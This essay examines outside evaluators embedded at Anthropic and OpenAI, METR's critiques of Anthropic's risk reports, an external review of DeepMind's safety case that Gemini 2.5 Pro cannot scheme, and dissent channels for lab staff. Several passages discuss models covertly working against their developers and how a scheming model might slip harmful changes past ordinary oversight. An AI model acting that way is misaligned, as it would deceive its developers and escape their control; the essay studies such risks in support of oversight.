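The METR team has desks and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessors. It cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but that it will generally try to share such details when the reason is strong enough. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

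METR got better publication terms than seemed likely a few days earlier. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The final terms suggest that an evaluator can bargain with a lab, at least when the lab has just publicly promised to let one in.

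### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, is sending six staff for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and choose its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in some of OpenAI's safety tests. Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and correct its training.

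Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says all four are good choices but thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but OpenAI has asked it more to help the safety staff with their work than to judge that work, so its agreement does little to correct an interest-driven belief among executives.

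Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most detailed one made public. It includes the useful principle that OpenAI may withhold or redact information for being confidential but not for being unfavourable. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess, and it can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others.

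The rule about what employees say is even stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff ran an important test on an old version of a model. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the test logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes interviews less useful as a source of facts that nobody has written down, and learning such facts is a large part of the reason to hold interviews.

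The main terms of the two closest arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models covertly work against OpenAI |
| Records and systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use, with a few exclusions | Material relevant to the agreed claims, models and periods |
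| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves which employees may talk to Apollo |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports with independent conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can criticize publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Power to delay a release | None announced | None announced |

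#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several researchers who think the agreements fall well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem to be really allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

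Tomek Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack and was one of three safety employees the company dismissed in October. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but not Altman's pledge.

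The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee can normally speak to a colleague without asking the company first. OpenAI's reply is a reasonable defence of starting small, but Altman could have promised a pilot project in the first place.

Letting OpenAI approve the employees Apollo interviews could bias a review even if nobody intends to hide anything. A manager who believes that training went well will tend to see the people who ran it smoothly as the best informed, and someone who left the project after an argument as a poor source. OpenAI could keep its approval process for trade secrets and still let Apollo choose some interviewees at random from the staff list.

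### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR was reviewing Anthropic's arguments long before METR staff began working inside the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's claim in February that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

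The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven of the 16 employees gave the answer that implied the least risk. Anthropic contacted the other five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR found several problems:

- The answer implying the least risk was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.
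- The survey told employees that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
- Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it received only summaries of these exchanges.
- One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the claim about all the participants was inaccurate.

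The follow-up is a good example of uneven standards of proof. Anthropic had reason to check for misunderstandings, but employees who gave the convenient answer could have misunderstood the question too. Anthropic could have asked all 16 employees, or a random half of them, to explain their answers.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based this conclusion on its own tests rather than Anthropic's evidence, and on the fact that customers had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Because customers were already using the model, the review could not have affected its original release. METR began work on 6 March, gave Anthropic a draft on 14 April and published the review in May.

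The visible effect was on the report's text. METR wrote one review of the version it had received and another that assumed Anthropic would correct the description of the survey. In March, METR had similarly published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. These corrections improve the record that the board and the public rely on, but they change only discussion or, at most, judgment.

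The terms of review also improved. In the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review, though it did not veto it or redact anything. METR said then that it wanted to limit the company to redactions, and the October scheme sets that limit.

#### A threshold at a factor of two

The August Risk Report led to a more serious disagreement, about whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, which is one of Anthropic's thresholds. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. The public version of the report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

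METR could also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

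In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

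One would expect an interest-driven belief in a case like this, because the estimate was very uncertain and close to the threshold, and being above the threshold would have been inconvenient. Anthropic may have sincerely described its best estimate, but the public version left out the uncertainty, and readers learned about it only because an outsider had seen both versions.

#### Eleven weeks of access

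The same day, METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, it examined internal data and interviewed employees. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall estimate was also about two, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Only someone with inside access could have found this, because the trend depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released.

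Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but this is weaker evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews. METR had criticized Anthropic in the spring for relying on a similar survey, since people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. The test scores support the main conclusion better, though they mostly measure well-specified tasks.

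*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it a bigger problem that no one else can examine it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and help other developers go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it also supports the company's commercial interests, so it would help to have someone else judge it. Anthropic could show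 the redacted evidence to a second reviewer, under the same duty of secrecy, who would publish only whether METR's conclusions followed from it.

#### The delayed training run

On 30 November, less than a month after METR's findings, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. The company also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable.

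But the timing makes it doubtful that METR's report caused the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a filing to investors on 26 October, ten days before the report came out. METR's researchers had been inside the company since August and may have influenced managers in conversation, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

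The commentary also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can confirm when training starts. If managers gave METR's embedded team the planned date of each major training run and release, the team might be able to report later which dates managers had moved and what reasons they had recorded at the time. The team would need no trade secrets beyond the schedule itself, and its reports would provide some of the missing evidence about whether decisions change.

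### Reviewing DeepMind's safety case from outside

Reviewers with little access can still find important faults if the company publishes its argument. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly working against its developer. The company reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of at least one of these.

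*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders examined this argument. Each worked on it for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four months of full-time work in total. They proceeded as follows:

1. They studied safety cases and a method for assessing them called Assurance 2.0, which looks for any credible doubt that could change the conclusion.
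2. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and listed concerns.
3. The group checked the purpose, scope and logic of the argument.
4. They drew up their own description of the system, because the safety case did not include one.
5. They brainstormed ways in which the model could cause severe harm and worked out four in detail.
6. They looked for counterexamples, read the literature that DeepMind had cited, and assessed how strongly the test results supported the conclusion.
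7. They developed the three most promising arguments against the safety case.

Reading alone first is sensible for the same reason that groups should collect private preferences before a meeting.

#### The gaps they found

The most basic problem was that the reviewers couldn't tell which decision the safety case supported. DeepMind might have used it when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, or it might have been only exploratory research.

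The safety case also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. It was unclear whether "the model" included the tools and memory it might use, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The scope of deployment matters because a model that helps maintain Google's search engine could do damage that a model in a small research group could not.

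DeepMind had set no clear limit on how long the argument would remain valid. The company is working to increase some of the abilities that make scheming possible, because they also make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state in the safety case what behaviour would make it invalid, which would amount to a stopping condition.

The reviewers' most important objection was to DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, but supported this mainly with a short analogy. The reviewers found two cases in which a single change that passed ordinary controls did enormous damage. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012,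 a software error made the trading firm Knight Capital send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

The examples weaken DeepMind's argument but don't refute it. Both were accidents, and a model that deliberately prepared such a change might need some skill to avoid suspicion. The Knight Capital loss was also below the reviewers' limit of $1 billion. Still, if harmless-looking mistakes of the same size get through, a harmful change seems unlikely to need the stealth of an exceptionally skilled human. If less stealth is enough, tests showing that a model lacks exceptional stealth are poor evidence that it is safe.

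#### What the review led to

The reviewers recommend that a developer give outside reviewers the information they themselves had to guess at, including the decision at issue, the definition of harm, a description of the system and its users, and the hazard analysis behind the argument. Outside reviewers should then, they recommend, do their own analysis of how harm could happen and compare it with the developer's. They are less enthusiastic about formal methods for weighing the strength of evidence. The two reviewers who tried such methods found the process valuable but its outputs not directly useful.

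They also praise DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests. The praise is fair, since a vaguer safety case would have been harder to criticize. But companies could respond to such criticism by publishing less, unless regulators or customers come to expect this level of detail.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but it had not agreed to answer the objections or reconsider anything. The review appeared in April 2026, long after Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it could not have changed the decision to release that model. It could still affect a later release decision if DeepMind uses a similar argument for a newer model.

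Four months of work is not much for a company of Google's size. DeepMind could commission the same kind of review for its next safety case, provide the missing documents, and wait for the result before deciding how widely its employees may use the model.

### Doubts about the reviewers' independence

The most common criticism of the new arrangements is that the labs choose their own reviewers. The Indian audit trial gives good reason to distrust this practice. Assigning reviewers at random would be difficult, since very few organizations have the necessary skills. A more practical change would be to let Anthropic's Trust choose from a list of qualified reviewers and let the company object only for stated reasons, such as a security risk.

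Payment is less of a problem for METR than for the auditors in India. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to METR's *Updates*. But it relies on AI companies for access to their models and free use of them, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering, so it may still need their goodwill.

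Other reviewers have closer commercial ties. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, which also helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models. That is awkward because Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz counts Goodfire's refusal in its favour, but a firm that OpenAI may still want to buy is not in a good position to judge OpenAI.

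Social ties are harder to measure. AI safety is a small field in which people often move between labs and the organizations that evaluate them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Evaluators who share an office with a lab's researchers may also come to share their assumptions, as some resident bank examiners did. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning and questioned whether the company had crossed its own threshold, which is some evidence against this. But both of METR's reviews of automated research accepted the conclusion that the risk was low, which may have been correct. A better test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous to release and Anthropic disagrees.

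The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents, since it will receive as many as an employee does. John Strand, who owns another security company, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight that people have been asking for. Both can be right, since six people can investigate a few important claims thoroughly but not audit the whole lab. Anthropic should not treat the subjects they had no time for as if they had passed a review.

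Finally, a lab can withdraw access that it gave voluntarily. Even if the lab never threatens to do so, an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Apollo's agreement has this weakness even if OpenAI keeps every term, because the project lasts four months and OpenAI can decide whether there will be another. A lab could reduce the problem by committing to a minimum period of several years and by agreeing that an evaluator who loses access may publish a final statement about the reasons.

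Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims against non-public information and judge its practices against relevant standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

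Apollo's pilot is closer to the lowest level, because it covers selected claims for a few months and OpenAI controls much of the access. METR's role at Anthropic is more continuous but still depends on the company's cooperation. Publishing the level of each review would make it harder for a lab to present a brief look at one question as a full audit, but it would not make managers act on the findings. To get managers to act, the lab would also have to give the reviewers its draft decision while it could still change, and answer their objections in writing before going ahead.

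## Protecting and rewarding people who disagree

A lab can answer objections in writing only if its employees raise them. Outside reviewers depend on employees too, because an engineer often knows about a badly run test long before it appears in any document. But employees who speak up can lose a promotion or a job, while most of the benefit goes to the company or the public. An organization that wants to hear disagreement has to reduce that risk, and it may also need to reward employees who speak up.

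### The procedure

Suppose a security engineer at an AI lab thinks a new model's safeguards aren't ready, and her manager, who wants to release the model in June, tells her to drop the subject.

1. The engineer sends a written objection to somebody outside her manager's chain of command, such as a designated board member. She names the decision, gives her evidence and proposes an alternative. She may leave out her name.
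2. The executive who will approve the release replies in writing within a set time, perhaps ten working days, and in any case before the decision is final.
3. The lab promises not to punish her. If she later receives a poor rating, a worse job or a dismissal, she can appeal to someone outside the company who may read her file and reverse the decision.
4. The lab rewards useful objections with credit toward promotion, an award or money. Somebody other than her manager decides who receives them.

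Researchers have run randomized trials on how safe employees feel speaking up and on awards for helping colleagues. Most of the evidence on reply deadlines and appeals comes from the history of one government department.

### Feeling safe to speak

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without the others holding it against them. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School made the idea well known with a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by discussing errors, and the teams that did this performed better. But success may also make a team feel safe, so this kind of comparison can't show which comes first.

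Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe tested whether managers can increase psychological safety in their teams (*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, 2022). Fernández Castro's *Managing Culture* (2025), a dissertation by one of the three, gives the full results for 544 teams at Sandoz, which was then Novartis's generic-drug division. Over six weeks in 2021, some randomly chosen managers received emails encouraging regular one-to-one meetings, with a guide to discussing each employee's needs and aspirations. Others received the same emails with a guide to removing obstacles to each employee's work. A control group heard only that a study was under way.

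Teams whose managers had the guide about personal needs ended up 1.7 points higher on a 100-point scale of psychological safety than the control group, which had started at about 83. The guide about obstacles had half the effect, which was not statistically significant. Among the third of teams that started lowest, the gain from discussing personal needs was almost five points, although the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

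Neither guide changed employees' answers about whether they felt free to speak their mind in the company as a whole "without fear of negative consequences". The engineer in the example needs that company-wide safety because she is taking her objection to people above her manager.

The trial measured how safe people felt, not whether they raised more objections or made better decisions. Teams that felt safer also reported more encouragement to experiment, but this was a correlation between survey answers. Klocke's training made groups discuss more without improving their choices, so a lab shouldn't treat more discussion as evidence that its decisions have changed.

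### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. The channel lets American staff send the Secretary of State their disagreements with policy without their superiors' approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), the department's policy planning staff has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply.

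Few people use the channel. The Congressional Research Service reports more than 200 messages between 1971 and 1995, or eight to nine a year. The department had about 25,000 American employees in 2017.

Known cases of a message changing a decision are rarer still. In 2016, 51 diplomats proposed a different policy on Syria, and in 2017 nearly 1,000 opposed President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries, but neither message appears to have changed policy. The Congressional Research Service names one apparent exception, a 1992 message about Bosnia that has received some of the credit for the Dayton peace agreement of 1995. That message leaked, so publicity may have contributed as much as the channel itself.

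The journalist Kai Bird interviewed dozens of people about the channel's early years for *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (1984). He reports that one message led the department to put up signs warning American drivers about a dangerous highway in Panama. Another won a narrow exception to a ban on voting for new United Nations spending. In a third case, junior officials objected to an American vote to seat the Khmer Rouge as Cambodia's delegation at the United Nations. Their message persuaded Secretary of State Cyrus Vance for a while, but the bureau responsible for the region changed his mind back, and the vote stayed the same.

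The Foreign Service Journal (2023) is more favourable, saying that dissents have led officials to adapt policies and shift timelines, and have influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. A shifted timeline would count as a changed decision, but the recent messages are classified, so outsiders can't check the claim. The public cases may also make dissent look less effective than it is, because diplomats have more reason to leak a message that failed than one that worked.

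#### Making the reply count

The early plans for the channel did not require anyone to act on a dissent. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the chair of the Open Forum, a staff group for debating policy, objected, and in 1972 the department made its policy planning staff responsible for the messages.

Even so, the replies were often of little use. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who ran the office for Cyprus, objected to Henry Kissinger's policy there. Bird reports that Boyatt lost his post within days, and that the department took five months to reply and confirmed only that it had received his message. Ten years later, a group within the Open Forum complained that neither the Secretary nor the under secretary ever saw the dissents.

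An official who handled one country's affairs told Bird that he didn't read cables from embassies when he was busy. He said that a memo made a difference when a policy-maker had to tick yes or no on it. A lab could do the same by attaching the engineer's objection to the form that the chief executive signs to approve the release. The form would have a box for accepting or rejecting the objection and a space for the reason.

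### Protection from retaliation

The State Department has long promised in its rules to strictly enforce freedom from reprisal for people who use its Dissent Channel. Arthur Purcell's case shows that such a promise may offer little protection. Purcell reported on labour affairs from Melbourne, and his embassy disagreed with his view that communists did not control the Australian unions. When the embassy stopped forwarding his reports in 1977, he sent as many as a dozen through the channel. He received the lowest rating of his career, and a new ambassador asked for his transfer.

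Purcell appealed to the Foreign Service Grievance Board. In 1978 it found that he had been penalized for using the channel and ordered the poor ratings removed from his file. By then he had taken early retirement. The board refused to reprimand the two ambassadors because they were political appointees and had no personnel files to put a reprimand in.

Purcell's appeal established the facts, which is more than most dissenters achieve, but it came too late to help his career. A lab's outside arbitrator would therefore need the power to suspend a transfer or dismissal while investigating it. The board also criticized Purcell's "somewhat 'angular' personality" and noted that some supervisors admired his independence while others saw it as stubbornness. A manager who gives a critic a poor rating may sincerely believe that the critic is difficult to work with, but that belief can also be interest-driven.

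*New Report Finds Policy Dissent Channels for Federal Workers Fall Short*, from POGO, a group that monitors the US government, recommends that agencies allow anonymous dissent, let staff appeal when an agency rejects their argument, and publish figures on use of the channels and reported retaliation. Anonymity is useful, but an executive can't easily ask an anonymous author for more detail, and in a team of five everyone may guess who wrote the message.

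Employees also pay attention to what their leaders think of dissent. Bird counts 28 messages in 1977, when the Carter administration encouraged them, and five in 1983 under Reagan. Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* (2023) reports that the retired ambassador Eric Rubin called the channel healthier than at any time in his 38-year career, after what he described as some hostility under Trump. If a lab's protection for dissenters depends on its chief executive's goodwill, they could lose that protection just as quickly.

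### Paying people who expose problems

The best evidence on payment concerns fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator.

An employee who provides evidence that a company defrauded the US government can claim 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Such cases are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In one study, employees exposed 41 percent of health care frauds but only 14 percent of frauds in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for some other characteristics of the industries. Because the rewards were not assigned at random, something else could still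 explain the difference. For example, employees may notice fraud more easily in a hospital than in a bank.

The employees who won these cases collected $46.7 million on average. But of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent alleged that, as a result of whistleblowing, they had lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. In 45 percent of the cases the whistleblower stayed unnamed, which suggests that many feared retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, although their data end only two years after it became law.

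In an earlier version of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that rewards helped to expose fraud without increasing frivolous lawsuits, which is evidence against critics' worry that rewards encourage baseless claims. *Whistleblower Reward Programs Work, Harvard Business School Study Says* reports that research doesn't support the related fear that employees will skip internal channels and go straight to regulators. Its publisher, Constantine Cannon, is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

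Rewards may also deter fraud. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* describes Berger and Lee's study of the Dodd-Frank Act, which in 2010 introduced federal rewards for reporting securities fraud. A score for the likelihood of fraud fell by up to 22 percent among companies not already affected by state whistleblower laws.

These results apply better to strategic misrepresentation than to interest-driven belief. A court can establish that a company billed the government for treatment it never gave. But if executives sincerely overestimate a model's safeguards, an engineer who disagrees has no crime to report and no recovered money to share. A lab could still pay for facts that somebody can check, such as proof that a safety test used an old version of the model.

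### How rewards can misfire

If objections earn credit toward promotion, some employees will object for the credit. A second trial in Fernández Castro's dissertation suggests how much employees' behaviour can depend on who will know about it. A Ugandan bank publicly honoured its most helpful employees in a randomly chosen half of 78 branches. Two months later it invited staff to write advice for low-performing colleagues, and varied who would learn that an employee had taken part.

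When nobody else would know, the awards made almost no difference, with 44 percent of staff taking part in branches with awards and 43 percent in the others. When colleagues in the branch would know, participation was 15 percent higher in branches with awards than in the others, and when top management would know, it was 30 percent higher.

Expert judges rated advice from the branches with awards slightly more novel and helpful, without knowing which branches had them. However, a serious objection often annoys executives, while helping a colleague rarely does. Employees who want to impress executives with their dissent therefore have a reason to object to something harmless rather than to the release date. Other people may also take an objection less seriously if they know its author earns a bonus for it.

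A lab could reduce dissent that is only for show by removing names from objections and having someone outside management judge how well each one used the evidence. The judge should do this before the outcome is known, and reward some objections that executives rejected. If the lab rewards only people who turn out to be right, an employee who is 30 percent sure of a serious fault will tend to keep quiet, even though the lab would want to hear about it.

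Rewards also do little to protect dissenters from later penalties. The diplomat Tex Harris reported on human rights in Argentina in 1977 and had to use the Dissent Channel after antagonizing his ambassador. He received extremely poor ratings, and by 1984 had not been promoted since that posting. That year the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' professional body, gave him an award for his courage. The association offers four awards for constructive dissent every year, according to The Foreign Service Journal, but it doesn't decide who gets promoted.

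One case is rarely enough to prove such a penalty. Suppose a lab promotes 30 percent of its engineers over two years, and an engineer who objected isn't among them. The same is true of 70 percent of her colleagues, so it is weak evidence of retaliation. But if ten people who objected all miss promotion, the probability of that happening by chance is about 3 percent, assuming they were otherwise typical. The lab could track the pay, ratings and promotions of everyone who uses the channel for several years and report the totals to the board.

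### What AI employees can rely on

OpenAI's exit agreement once required departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported this in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from the promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) describes the continuing dispute and an open letter that called for a way for employees to act if a leading lab endangers safety.

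Anthropic has a written policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It works roughly as follows:

1. An employee who suspects a breach can first make an informal inquiry. Anthropic introduced this option in an update that it released internally in February 2026 and published in March.
2. The employee can also file a report, anonymously if they prefer, through an outside reporting service called NAVEX. AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that board members can use the channel and that research partners and evaluators apparently can too.
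3. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The 2024 version of the scaling policy called for a separate route to the board for complaints about that officer.
4. Anthropic investigates, and it may not retaliate against the person who made the report.

The policy covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy, so the engineer in the example couldn't use it to argue that a release is unwise if it breaks no rule. This limit matters more since version 3.0 turned some of Anthropic's commitments into recommendations, because a company can't breach a recommendation. The officer who receives the reports also helps propose changes to the rules. Anthropic's oversight trust would be a more independent recipient, and Anthropic could let it hear disagreements as well as complaints about breaches.

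Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected lab employees whose work involves managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

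If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That rule would help with penalties that are hard to prove, but the law leaves much ordinary disagreement unprotected, such as arguing that safeguards need another month of work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had pressed for more caution. Balesni had written a proposal asking AI companies to avoid designs that would stop people from reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Korbak had been METR's contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower AI development.

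The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its investigators suspected the three researchers of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its investigation, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

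The researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorized him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he said talking to METR was his job. Wang says she was told she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately.

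In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also wrote that dismissals like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*.

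OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anybody for raising concerns. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but didn't say what it was. It also told reporters that the three had violated policies more than once, that the use of Signal was not the only reason, and that it had no problem with Wang's email access itself. It agreed with the letter's recommendations.

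Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but glad he was allowed to say so, which suggests OpenAI had tolerated open criticism. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but in November it signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors. But OpenAI also dismissed three of its most prominent internal advocates of outside scrutiny at once, and gave them no written reasons.

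In its public statements, OpenAI didn't identify the information the researchers had mishandled or say how it had treated other employees who did similar things. Its treatment of those employees would be the most useful evidence. If twenty employees had used Signal with outsiders and OpenAI had dismissed only the outspoken ones, the rule would look like a pretext. If it had also dismissed quieter employees for the same conduct, its account would be much more convincing.

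Both sides could also be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule, and managers tired of their criticism may have judged the breach more harshly than they would have if another colleague had committed it. The managers could have done this without realizing it, just as Anthropic's staff questioned only the inconvenient answers to their survey.

#### Why others may stay silent

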